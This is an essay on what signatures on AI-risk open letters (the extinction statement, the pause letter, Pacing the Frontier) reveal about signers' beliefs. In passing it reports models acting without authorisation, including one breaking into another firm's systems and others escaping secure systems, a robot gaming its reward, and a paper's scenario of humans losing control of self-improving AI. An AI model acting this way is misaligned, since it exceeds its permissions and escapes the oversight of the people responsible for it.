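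The letter *We Will Not Be Divided*, from February 2026, supported Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its technology for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "continue to refuse" the same demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signers employed by the two companies. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, all verified as current employees, about half of whom gave their names. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by March.

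These employees pressured their own managers over a possible government contract, which is riskier than agreeing with them. But the words "continue to refuse" imply that the companies had not yet given in, so the signers were not asking them to change course. The signatures are fairly strong evidence that the signers oppose surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they are not evidence of what the signers think about extinction.

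Signing Pacing the Frontier was much safer for most signatories because they worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, which both endorsed it. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. OpenAI said in its endorsement, which Zvi quotes, that the world may at some point need to pace the development of frontier models. Employees of the two companies who signed were publicly agreeing with management, and a few may have hoped management would notice.

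On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the discourse of rival laboratories was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. Meta's signers had less to gain at work than Anthropic's, and perhaps something to lose, so their signatures are probably better evidence of what they believe.

Some signers added comments, which take more effort and commit the writer to more than a signature alone. The saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier* contains 70 comments, from about 6% of the signers. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and also mentioned existential risk. Someone who signed only to please a colleague probably wouldn't write that under their own name. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", citing his distrust of governments. People who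 comment probably hold stronger or more complicated views than those who don't, so they are not a fair sample of all signers.

### Anonymous signatures

The share of signers who withhold their names gives a rough idea of how much signers fear the consequences of signing. The table also includes a letter from late 2025, which Paoli (2025) described in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*. Its signers warned Amazon's chief executive that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth".

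| Letter | Position towards the signers' employers | Signers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier, first day | Endorsed by Anthropic and OpenAI | 1,134 | 24% |
| A Right to Warn | Critical of how AI companies treat critics | 13 | 46% |
| We Will Not Be Divided, early count | Urged Google and OpenAI to refuse military demands | over 450 | about 50% |
| Letter by Amazon employees | Hostile to Amazon's approach to AI | over 1,000 | 100% |

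The more a letter opposed the signers' own employers, the larger the share of signers who stayed anonymous. With only four letters, this is just a rough pattern, and the organisers' rules also affect the share. All of the Amazon letter's signers were anonymous, which may mean that its organisers printed no names.

The pattern is less clear within Pacing the Frontier. On the first day, 67 of Google's 191 signers were anonymous (35%), compared with 128 of Anthropic's 533 (24%), 58 of OpenAI's 330 (18%) and 11 of Meta's 62 (18%). Fear of the employer can't be the only motive for anonymity. It could explain Google's higher share if Google's staff were less sure of their employer's approval, but then Meta's share should also be high and Anthropic's should be close to zero. Some people dislike having their names on political statements, worry about online abuse or may want to work for a less sympathetic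 company later. Meta's share may also be low because the people with most to fear didn't sign even anonymously.

An anonymous signature can be as good a sign of belief as a named one, provided the organisers have checked that it came from a real employee, as Engadget reported they did for *We Will Not Be Divided*. Anonymity removes most of the drawbacks of signing, but also most of the rewards. An anonymous signer gets no publicity and no credit from a manager, and even the colleague who sent them the link can't confirm that they signed. The main reason left to sign is to make the total larger, and mostly people who agree with the statement want that.

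Anonymity also raises the sign-up rate by making it easier for believers with something to lose to sign. The risk of signing was clearly not decisive at Google. Almost 400 of its employees had signed *We Will Not Be Divided* when Engadget counted, twice as many as signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day, even though the earlier letter put pressure on their own managers. The two counts come from different stages, but a letter's reach and the strength of people's feelings seem to matter at least as much as the risk.

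Employees can also take steps that require much more sacrifice than signing a statement. Fortune (2026) reported in September on a researcher who resigned from Anthropic to warn that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Anyone who leaves such a job gives up a high salary, and few people would do so over a danger they did not believe in. But a resignation is evidence of only one person's views, and a researcher who has other reasons to leave gives up less by resigning.

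### Pressure to sign at OpenAI

Pressure from colleagues favoured signing the November 2023 letter to OpenAI's board. According to the Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of 770 employees signed. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a board member had helped to dismiss Altman. Staff had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend to change sides, and he signed a demand for the board's resignation, including his own.

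The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman, according to Fortune (2023). Business Insider later spoke to current and former employees, one of whom called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another said that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that millions of dollars were at stake. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) repeated both remarks. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* added that some employees had felt pressured to sign. These accounts don't show how many of the 747 felt that way.

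When nearly everyone signs, a refusal becomes stronger evidence of a person's opinion than a signature. Suppose that half of a company's staff support a demand, and that 99% of supporters and 80% of the others sign, the others mainly because their colleagues have. A signature then raises the probability of support only from 50% to 55%, but a refusal lowers it to 5%, because only 1% of supporters refuse, compared with 20% of the others. Colleagues and managers can make the same calculation. Once 747 of 770 employees had signed the letter, only 23 people's support would have been in doubt, and the fear of being one of them is a reason to sign.

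They could also have been wrong about some of the 23. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, has said he agreed the board should resign but objected to details of the letter, especially that it did not require an independent new board. He also said there was pressure to sign, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI fired him the following year, accusing him of leaking sensitive information, which he denies, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He says a lawyer had questioned him about his loyalty and his conduct during the board crisis.

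From this, thezvi argues that if the company did freeze out those who refused to sign, many of the signers probably signed to protect themselves. That follows, but one disputed dismissal doesn't establish that the company froze people out. The dismissal also happened months after the letter, so it can explain the signatures only if people expected something like it when they signed.

The letter remains strong evidence that almost all the staff wanted Altman back, because money and loyalty both gave them reason to. But it is weak evidence that they would have left, or that they thought he was the best person to run the company.

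### The charge against company leaders

On the day the extinction statement was released, critics said the company leaders who signed it were serving their own interests. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to someone who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight.

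Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* quoted critics who made the charge in more detail. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the statement made the companies' technology look far more powerful than it is and drew attention from the harm the technology was already doing. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face thought firms such as OpenAI wanted people to stop asking about consent for the use of their data and about false information from chatbots. Vice also noted that Altman had threatened the week before to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI law, which would have required the company to disclose the copyrighted material in its training data.

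A related charge is that large companies want strict rules because small rivals could not afford to follow them. The Next Web, which reported this objection to Pacing the Frontier, called it "a charge, not a proven motive". The suspicion of marketing has also lasted. ProMarket reported that some critics saw the security measures around Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as a gimmick. It recalled that OpenAI had once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the predicted large-scale harm did not appear after OpenAI released it.

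The usual reply is that a company acts against its own interest when it says its product could cause extinction. Such a warning may frighten customers, put off recruits and invite regulation, so a leader who did not believe it would have good reason to keep quiet. Courts reason similarly when they accept some second-hand statements that were damaging to the person who made them. Nolan similarly called Pacing the Frontier striking for an industry under "enormous commercial pressure" to keep building.

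This reply is weaker for the extinction statement than it looks. A carmaker that announces a fault in its own brakes loses sales, but it would lose almost none by signing a declaration that road deaths should be a global priority, because the declaration doesn't mention its cars and its competitors have signed too. The extinction statement is like that declaration, since it names no company or existing product. The leaders who signed it risked some alarm about the industry as a whole and got a good deal of attention in return.

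The charge doesn't show that the signers are insincere, because a person can believe a warning and also profit from it. Rushkoff himself told Popular Science, "They mean well. Most of them." But a motive for signing does mean that non-believers in the same position might have signed too, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. If 60% of company leaders who believe the warning would sign it, and 40% of those who don't, the ratio is 1.5, and a signature raises a prior of 20% to 27%. A signature would be evidence against belief only if non-believers were more likely to sign than believers, and the critics gave no reason to think so.

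Better evidence about the leaders comes from what they said and did at other times. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed and had products to advertise, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Their later conduct is harder to interpret. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web, objected to Pacing the Frontier by saying that the leaders who signed it "could just stop". But a leader who believes the warning may also think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Leaders could therefore keep building whether or not they believe the warning, so the fact that these companies did so is weak evidence of what their leaders believe.

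A company that pauses training loses time to its competitors, so a pause is stronger evidence of concern than a signature. Fortune reported that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Both were reportedly working on more powerful models. The pauses are some evidence of real concern, but a company whose model has just broken into another firm's systems has legal and commercial reasons to investigate, whatever it thinks about extinction.

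Most versions of the charge don't apply to the academics who signed the extinction statement, so their signatures still need explaining even if a reader discounts those of the company leaders. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, wasn't selling a chatbot or protecting an AI company from smaller rivals. Hinton had left Google earlier that month. Academics do have interests, since public alarm can bring them grants, invitations and influence, but they also risked more ridicule from colleagues than a chief executive did.

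## What signers of a short text agreed to

A signer can sincerely endorse a statement without believing what newspaper readers take it to mean. Hinton has explained his fears in public many times, but most signers have published only their names, so readers have to infer their beliefs from a short text that fits many different ones.

### The extinction statement phrase by phrase

The extinction statement makes one claim, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and adds a comparison, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

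Mitigating a risk means making it less likely or less harmful. The signers did not agree to reduce the risk by any particular amount or means. A professor who wants more money for safety research and a campaigner who wants to ban large models can both accept that wording. A critic writing in Undark asked what action to mitigate the risk would "even look like". The sentence doesn't specify any action, so the list of signers isn't evidence that they support any particular law or treaty.

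The phrase "the risk of extinction" implies that a risk exists, but doesn't specify how large it is or when extinction might happen. One signer may be thinking of 2030 and another of 2230.

The words "from AI" cover several kinds of disaster. An AI system might act against the people who built it, or people might use AI to design a pathogen. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, called the phrase ambiguous but thought it implied "an autonomous rogue agent". They objected that a malicious person using AI could do the same harm much earlier. They offered this as a criticism of the statement, but somebody who shared the worry could have signed because of it.

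Saying that something "should be a global priority" is a judgement about what the world ought to do, so it depends on values and on what seems achievable as well as on the size of the risk. The organisers wrote "a global priority", and governments have dozens of priorities, so people who would rank AI first and people who would rank it twentieth could both agree to the wording. Lazar and colleagues took global priorities more narrowly, to be the most important and urgent problems that humanity faces.

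"Alongside" can mean that two things belong on the same list or that they rank equally. A hospital can list falls alongside infections among its safety priorities without claiming that falls kill as many patients. The statement also compares human extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, which could kill huge numbers of people without killing everyone. Depending on which half of the sentence they focus on, readers may think of the end of the species or of something like Covid-19.

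### Signing at 0.1%, 5% and 50%

Three researchers who put the probability that AI causes human extinction at 0.1%, 5% and 50% could all sign the same short text without misreading it. With about 8 billion people alive, these probabilities correspond to 8 million, 400 million and 4 billion expected deaths. The first researcher thinks extinction very unlikely but wants some protection against it, as people insure a house against a fire they don't expect. The second thinks it unlikely but far too probable to ignore, and the third thinks it as likely as not.

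People can sign the same short text and still disagree about almost everything a government might do next. One signer might be content with more research and some testing of new models, while another might want to stop development altogether. Their shared sentence wouldn't settle whether a government should fund a laboratory or close one.

Someone who thinks the risk is higher doesn't necessarily have a stronger reason to sign. A person who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a global effort could halve it expects that effort to save 40 million lives (0.5% of 8 billion). A person who puts it at 50% but thinks the effort would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points expects it to save 4 million. The second person has less reason to make mitigation a priority, and might refuse to sign because the cause looks hopeless.

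People also differ in how much risk they will accept. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the pause letter, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. Other people might accept a 1% risk for the sake of new medicines. A signature shows at most that the signer's estimate of the risk is higher than the risk they would accept, and readers don't know either number.

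Readers therefore cannot calculate an average probability from the list. The average among the signers could be below 1% or above 50%. The organisers could have narrowed this range by asking each signer for a probability and a date, as surveys do, although answers to such questions depend on the wording.

### "On scale with nuclear war"

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, gave journalists a stronger version. It headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" and attributed this warning to top AI scientists. The headline leaves out the word "priority", so it compares the size of the risks rather than how much attention they deserve.

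It isn't clear whether the headline means that extinction from AI and nuclear war are equally probable, equally deadly or equally urgent, and signers of the sentence didn't agree to any of these claims. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1% and of nuclear war at 10% could sign the sentence, but would have to reject the headline if it refers to probability.

In the press release, the organisers described the signers as "establishing" extinction risk from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Hendrycks added that AI needs "the same level of effort" as the world has made to reduce the risk of nuclear war. But the preamble on the Center for AI Safety's website described the signers only as people who take some of the most severe risks seriously, a description that fits someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

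Journalists also changed the wording. Roose wrote that the signers wanted society to consider AI a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", which takes "alongside" to mean equal in rank. That is a natural reading, and Hendrycks evidently shared it. But the organisers had collected signatures for the sentence itself, and at least one signer did not expect the coverage that followed.

### Bruce Schneier's clarification

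Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about computer security, signed the extinction statement. On 1 June 2023, two days after its release, he said in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that the press coverage had surprised him. He cited a New York Times headline about a "Risk of Extinction" and a BBC headline that said AI could lead to extinction. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote.

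He had thought the sentence meant that AI poses a risk similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He had argued at a security conference about a month earlier that humanity's power was outgrowing its systems of governance, and had mentioned AI with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons. When the statement reached him, he put AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons "in the same bucket". He thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar".

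Schneier wrote that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than on the comparisons, and that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

His views had not changed in those two days. He quoted his 2018 book, where he had written that he was less worried about AI than about other technologies, and that most of its security risks already existed in simpler systems. A driverless car, for example, shares most of its risks with an internet-connected car that has a driver. He did worry about catastrophes from AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world and because one flaw can expose every machine of the same type. Someone who had seen only his name on the list could not have predicted his clarification.

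His post runs to several hundred words, but one part is still ambiguous. He quoted a passage by Lazar and colleagues saying most signers believed that runaway AI is "a way off yet" but will someday occur, and added, "I agree with that." He may have meant that the passage described the other signers correctly, or that he shared their belief. If he shared it, his denial may apply only to current and near-future AI, and he would be closer to the signed sentence than he first appears.

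Other signers may have read the sentence as he did and kept quiet, because correcting oneself in public is embarrassing and few signers have a widely read blog. The number of public corrections is therefore only a minimum for the number of signers who read it that way.

### A guess about most of the signers

Lazar and colleagues guessed that most signers thought runaway AI would need a significant scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They did not interview or poll the signers, and the passage that Schneier quoted begins with "We think".

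Lazar and colleagues argued that if the company leaders who signed believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. Likewise, they argued, the researchers who signed should have stopped trying to make such systems safe and called for their elimination. Since none of this happened, Lazar and colleagues concluded that the signers must have a more distant danger in mind.

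The guess is weakest in linking belief to behaviour. As the previous section noted, leaders may keep building a technology they fear. A researcher may likewise think safety work is the best available response to a near-term danger. Lazar and colleagues also needed the guess to support their own argument that present harms deserve more attention than extinction.

The guess was nevertheless reasonable, and a later remark by Hinton gives it some support. According to Dong (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Hinton wrote in October 2026 that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself is old, but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. If so, many of them presumably thought it was further off in May 2023. But Hinton was speaking of frontier researchers in general, and the signers also include climate scientists, lawyers and politicians.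 Nobody has published figures on what the signers believed about timing.

### Other signers' explanations

Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, explained his signature in a Michigan Public radio interview, *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*. When the interviewer asked whether unregulated AI would mean the end of civilisation, he didn't answer yes or no. He described a robot that earns a reward for every inch it gets off the ground and so climbs a ladder instead of learning to jump. A self-driving car or a weapon that followed instructions as literally could do something much worse.

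When asked about harms that had already occurred, Niekum named the spread of misinformation and false arrests of Black people after facial recognition errors. He called the harms a spectrum, and said one reason for the statement was that researchers had neglected both short-term and long-term harms. The signed sentence doesn't mention short-term harms. Niekum seems to have believed what he signed, but he understood it as part of a broader argument that many critics of the statement would have supported.

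Mustafa Suleyman's view is harder to determine. He signed as chief executive of Inflection AI, and less than four months later he told MIT Technology Review that "the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction". Fortune (2023) reported the remark and his view that there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss, such as privacy, bias and online moderation. He may have changed his mind, signed for one of the reasons in the previous section, or read the sentence loosely. He was also complaining about how much people talked about the risk, so he may have thought it was real but got too much attention. That would still be an odd view for someone who had just called mitigating it a global priority.

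Niekum, Schneier and Suleyman are three of more than 350 signers, and their views are known because they spoke to journalists or wrote a blog. Their accounts show that signers understood the sentence differently, but not how common each understanding was. Measuring that would require asking many signers the same questions.

### Interviews with signers of the pause letter

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023), did something close to this for the pause letter in *Why They're Worried*. They wrote to the first hundred signers whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They asked for a half-hour interview and offered two short online forms to people without the time. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions in response, and spoke to 21 signers.

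Almost none of the 37 signed with much hope of a six-month pause, the letter's central demand. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer had expected one. Most of the 37 did not envision the apocalyptic scenarios that parts of the letter describe. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, who wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger" first.

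Vardi also told them he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read all of it. A journalist who cited any of these three signatures as proof of support for a pause would have been mistaken.

They had signed because of the effect they expected the letter to have. Baeza-Yates saw that the famous names at the top would give it public impact. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, wanted to attract regulators' attention, and Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave cautious companies some cover. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that you "don't agree with everything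 when you sign a document like this", but that you weigh it up and sign if the overall sentiment is right.

The signers' worries varied too. They talked about disinformation, lost jobs, fraud with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, poorly paid data labellers and the power of a few companies. Some, including Koppel, worried mainly about extinction. Every contributor thought companies were developing AI too fast, and none thought the free market could be left to govern it.

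Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a class and were open about its limits. The sample is small, and MIT is overrepresented. It is also self-selected twice, because its members chose to sign the letter and then chose to reply. Signers with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than those who agreed with every line and had little to add. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May 2023, after weeks of public criticism of the letter, when signers might have wanted to distance themselves from its less popular parts.

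The bounds from the earlier section show how much the missing replies matter. The paper gives no exact count of those who expected a pause, but suppose 3 of the 37 did and 34 did not. If all of the other 106 people who received an email expected a pause, the share of the 143 who did not would be 24%. If none of them did, it would be 98%. These were also early signers, most of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached directly, so their answers are weak evidence about the thousands who later signed through the website.

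The named interviews are much stronger evidence than the proportions. Vardi and Baeza-Yates are prominent computer scientists who approved how the paper presented them, and they signed a text they largely rejected. Other signers probably did the same, since it is unlikely that the only ones who did happened to answer two students' emails.

### How much a text says and how many people sign

Organisers can learn more from each signature by adding claims to the text, but each added claim gives some people a reason not to sign. Suppose that of 1,000 employees at an AI company, 800 think the world needs a way to slow AI development. Of these, 500 also think AI could cause extinction, and 200 of those 500 want a slowdown now. A text with only the first claim has 800 potential signers, and a text with all three has 200. In the signing equation, adding claims lowers *a*, the share who agree.

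This assumes that people sign only if they agree with everything. Rosman's description of weighing up the letter suggests that many sign without full agreement, in which case readers can infer less from a longer text than it seems. Take a letter with ten claims, each of which 70% of the signers accept. If their opinions on the claims are independent, fewer than 3% of them accept all ten. Opinions on related claims usually go together, so the real share would be higher, but each claim would still have the support of only 70% of the people listed.

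The extinction statement seems to have benefited from its brevity. Meyer (2023) noted on the day of its release that its signers included many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter two months earlier. Its length probably mattered less than the fact that it asked nobody to do anything. The pause letter had asked companies to stop training their next models. The Superintelligence Statement is also very short, but it demands a prohibition, and no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed it when the Future of Life Institute checked.

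Pacing the Frontier is about 160 words long, longer than the extinction statement and shorter than the pause letter. Zvi, who supports it, placed it on the "Pareto frontier" between how much a letter says and who will sign it, meaning that it could not have been blunter without losing signers or attracted more signers without giving up content.

He pointed to several choices by the drafters. They asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown. They used the word "pace", which, unlike "pause" and "shutdown", people had not already argued over. They also avoided spelling out the threat to human existence, so that people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face".

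Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the drafters had conceded too much. Zvi reproduced his criticism clause by clause. The letter opens by saying that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares took this as a polite way of saying that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

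Soares suspected that outsiders would take "address emerging risks" to mean recent incidents in which models broke out of secure systems, while signers had in mind machines that could eventually replace humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approved of the ambiguity. Soares would have preferred to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. He argued that "may" already protected signers from claiming too much. Zvi liked the sentence but expected that many people would not have signed a text containing the word "stop".

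Neither of them could test this, because the organisers published only one version. If the organisers had shown different drafts to randomly chosen groups of employees, they could have compared sign-up rates to see how many people declined to sign because of each word.

The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* show that people with very different opinions signed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted to prepare because the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI with splitting the atom, which brought great benefits and great risks. Christian Ryan of Anthropic called an effort backed by the United States "existential" for liberty and prosperity.

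Zvi also quoted signers who had posted their reasons elsewhere. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know "whether or when" it would be necessary to slow down, but thought it negligent to have no plan. A colleague who writes as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Carroll and viemccoy would probably not agree on a law, but both could accept the request for tools.

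The same freedom limits what supporters can conclude from the list. Zvi wrote that the letter shows that many employees are "terrified of what might happen next". Gao's comment fits that description, but Ball's doesn't. Zvi also says the drafters chose wording that people could accept without sharing his view of the danger, so a signature can't show that the signer shares it.

Pacing the Frontier commits its signers to one fairly specific belief, that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Soares called that passage "solid". It gives a mechanism, automated AI research, which the extinction statement does not. A signer who thought AI progress was about to stall would have to disagree with the main reason for the request, so the signatures are better evidence of this belief than of any view about extinction.

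### A longer paper with 22 names

Two months after Pacing the Frontier, a much smaller group of 22 authors published a much longer text. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026), examines the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and development (R&D) and compress years of progress into months or less. The group includes Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all of whom wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

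The authors supplied most of what the extinction statement leaves out. In their account, AI systems that do research can be copied, unlike human researchers, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on frontier AI. These systems would help build better successors, which would speed up research again. The authors tentatively estimated that by mid-2028 AI would be able to carry out research projects that take months. In the worst case, they wrote, humans could lose control of AI systems and then lose their influence over the world or die out.

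The argument includes numbers that a critic can dispute. Dong explains that it depends on a quantity called *r*, which measures how much progress additional research effort brings. When *r* is above 1, each improvement in the AI systems doing the research leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research put *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9. If research became fully automated and *r* stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

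Chan and colleagues also recommended that governments place auditors inside AI companies, limit how fast capabilities grow, build the means to shut down dangerous experiments and develop ways to verify international agreements. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and expects no rapid progress could sign the extinction statement but would struggle to endorse these recommendations.

The paper leaves some doubt about what its authors believe. They regard an intelligence explosion as far from certain, and *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) lists some of the obstacles they acknowledge, such as shortages of computing power, slow training runs and diminishing returns. The paper's published summary gives no probability of extinction. Co-authors of a long document may also accept some passages for the sake of the whole, as Rosman did with the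 pause letter, though they usually have more chance than a signer to change what they dislike.

Andrew Barto's case shows why the additional text is useful. Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems through rewards, told Struckman and Kupiec in April 2023 that he worried about propaganda, careless engineering and systems that achieve the goal they were given instead of the one people wanted. He signed the extinction statement the following month. The interview and the signature didn't make clear whether he thought extinction was a serious possibility or had something more like Schneier's bucket in mind. The 2026 paper makes this much clearer, at least for his views in 2026.

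At least four of his co-authors had also signed the extinction statement: Hinton, Bengio, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Meta. Song, Pachocki and Clark had signed Pacing the Frontier. For these people, the paper shows that signing a short text was compatible with detailed and serious concern. It is not evidence about the hundreds of other signers, who may have less detailed views or different ones.

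A statement's organisers try to collect as many names as they can, while a paper usually lists the people who worked on it. Nobody invited 1,000 employees to join the paper's 22 authors, so the small number of authors isn't a sign of weak support, and the difference in numbers doesn't measure how many people the additional claims would have put off.

### Who would refuse to sign

Defenders of the extinction statement can accept all this and still argue that its 22 words exclude some people. A researcher who thinks extinction from AI is impossible, or so unlikely that the risk is negligible, has no reason to call mitigating it a global priority. On this view, the list shows that the signers don't consider the risk negligible, but not whether they put it at 0.1% or 50%.

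Some well-known refusals fit this reply. LeCun did not sign, and neither did Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning to a large online audience. A week later, Ng wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023) that he respected scientists who had signed but did not understand their fear. Both men evidently found enough content in the sentence to reject it.

The statement's wording doesn't always exclude people who reject the risk of extinction. Schneier did not think AI posed such a risk, but he signed because he focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he accepted. The wording would have excluded him if he had thought AI posed little danger. His signature was therefore misleading about his view of extinction, though it accurately reflected his broader belief that the dangers of AI are among the large problems on which governments should spend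 serious effort.

How much this weakens the list depends on how many signers resembled him, and even a small rate of misreading could matter if there are many sceptics. In a hypothetical field of 20,000 researchers, half think the risk is negligible. If 1% of that half misread the sentence and sign, they add 100 names. If 2.5% of the other half sign, they add 250, so sceptics make up 29% of the list.

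In this invented example, 250 signers still take the risk of extinction seriously. Over nine in ten of the more than 350 real signers would have to have misread the sentence, or signed it without believing it, for fewer than about 35 to take the risk seriously. Schneier's post shows that some misreading certainly occurred, but misreading on that scale is hard to believe because "extinction" is the sentence's fifth word.

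## Whether hundreds of names are hundreds of judgements

Even if every signer of the extinction statement meant it and read it as written, people could use the names in two ways. One is to count how many people hold the view. Somebody who fears AI only because Hinton does still fears it, so the count should include them. The other is to treat the number of experts who signed as a reason to think the danger is real, as politicians who cite the list usually do. The strength of that reason depends on what the signers know about the danger and whether they judged it for themselves.

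### Expertise in AI and in its effects

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defined an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than the vast majority of people, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions. If almost everyone is badly wrong about a subject, someone slightly less wrong is still not an expert. He also allowed a weaker sense of the word, for people who know the evidence and what leading researchers make of it, even if their own conclusions are wrong.

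There may be no experts in the stronger sense on whether AI could cause extinction, because nobody can yet tell whose beliefs about it are true. Some people are experts in the weaker sense, meaning that they have studied the arguments for and against. The job title "AI scientist" doesn't show that a signer is one of these experts, because a researcher can train large models for years without studying those arguments.

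Building AI systems and forecasting what they will do to society are different skills. An engineer who designs car engines knows how fast a car can go, but road deaths also depend on drivers, speed limits, seat belts and hospitals. Similarly, people who build large models may know how fast the models are improving and how often attempts to control them fail. Whether AI could cause extinction also depends on what companies would risk to stay ahead of rivals, how governments would react and whether doctors could contain a new pathogen. Levy (2024) points out that nobody has time to become an expert in more than a few subjects.

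People usually get better at forecasting if they make many predictions and soon learn which were right, as weather forecasters do. Goldman thought that past records might be a layperson's best evidence for choosing between experts. In 2000, only specialists could say whether people in Santa Fe would see an eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. Predictions of extinction don't allow such a check. If one comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it, and humanity's survival to 2100 wouldn't refute someone who put the risk at 5%. People can check forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year, but the signed lists don't show how accurate their signers' forecasts of this kind have been.

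The AI scientists' signatures still carry some weight. AI scientists have no record of predicting extinction, but neither does anyone else. Many arguments for the danger also include the technical claim that developers may fail to control a system more capable than themselves, and the people who build AI systems are the obvious ones to ask about that. Their signatures deserve less weight as evidence of how companies and governments would behave.

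### Which names bear on which claim

Hardly any signer of the Center for AI Safety's statement is an expert on everything it mentions. The signers the Center lists as "Other Notable Figures" have very different knowledge. They include the technology chiefs of OpenAI and Microsoft, who presumably know more about large models than many professors do. They also include Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has studied how a nuclear war would cool the planet. These three are better placed than most AI scientists to say how bad a nuclear war would be, but worse placed to say whether anyone can control advanced AI.

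The Superintelligence Statement's list is more mixed. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* gives the ten names shown first on the statement's front page when it had 32,214 signatories. Three of them, Bengio, Hinton and Russell, are AI researchers. The others are the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, the political commentator Glenn Beck, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former congressman Joe Crowley and Bannon.

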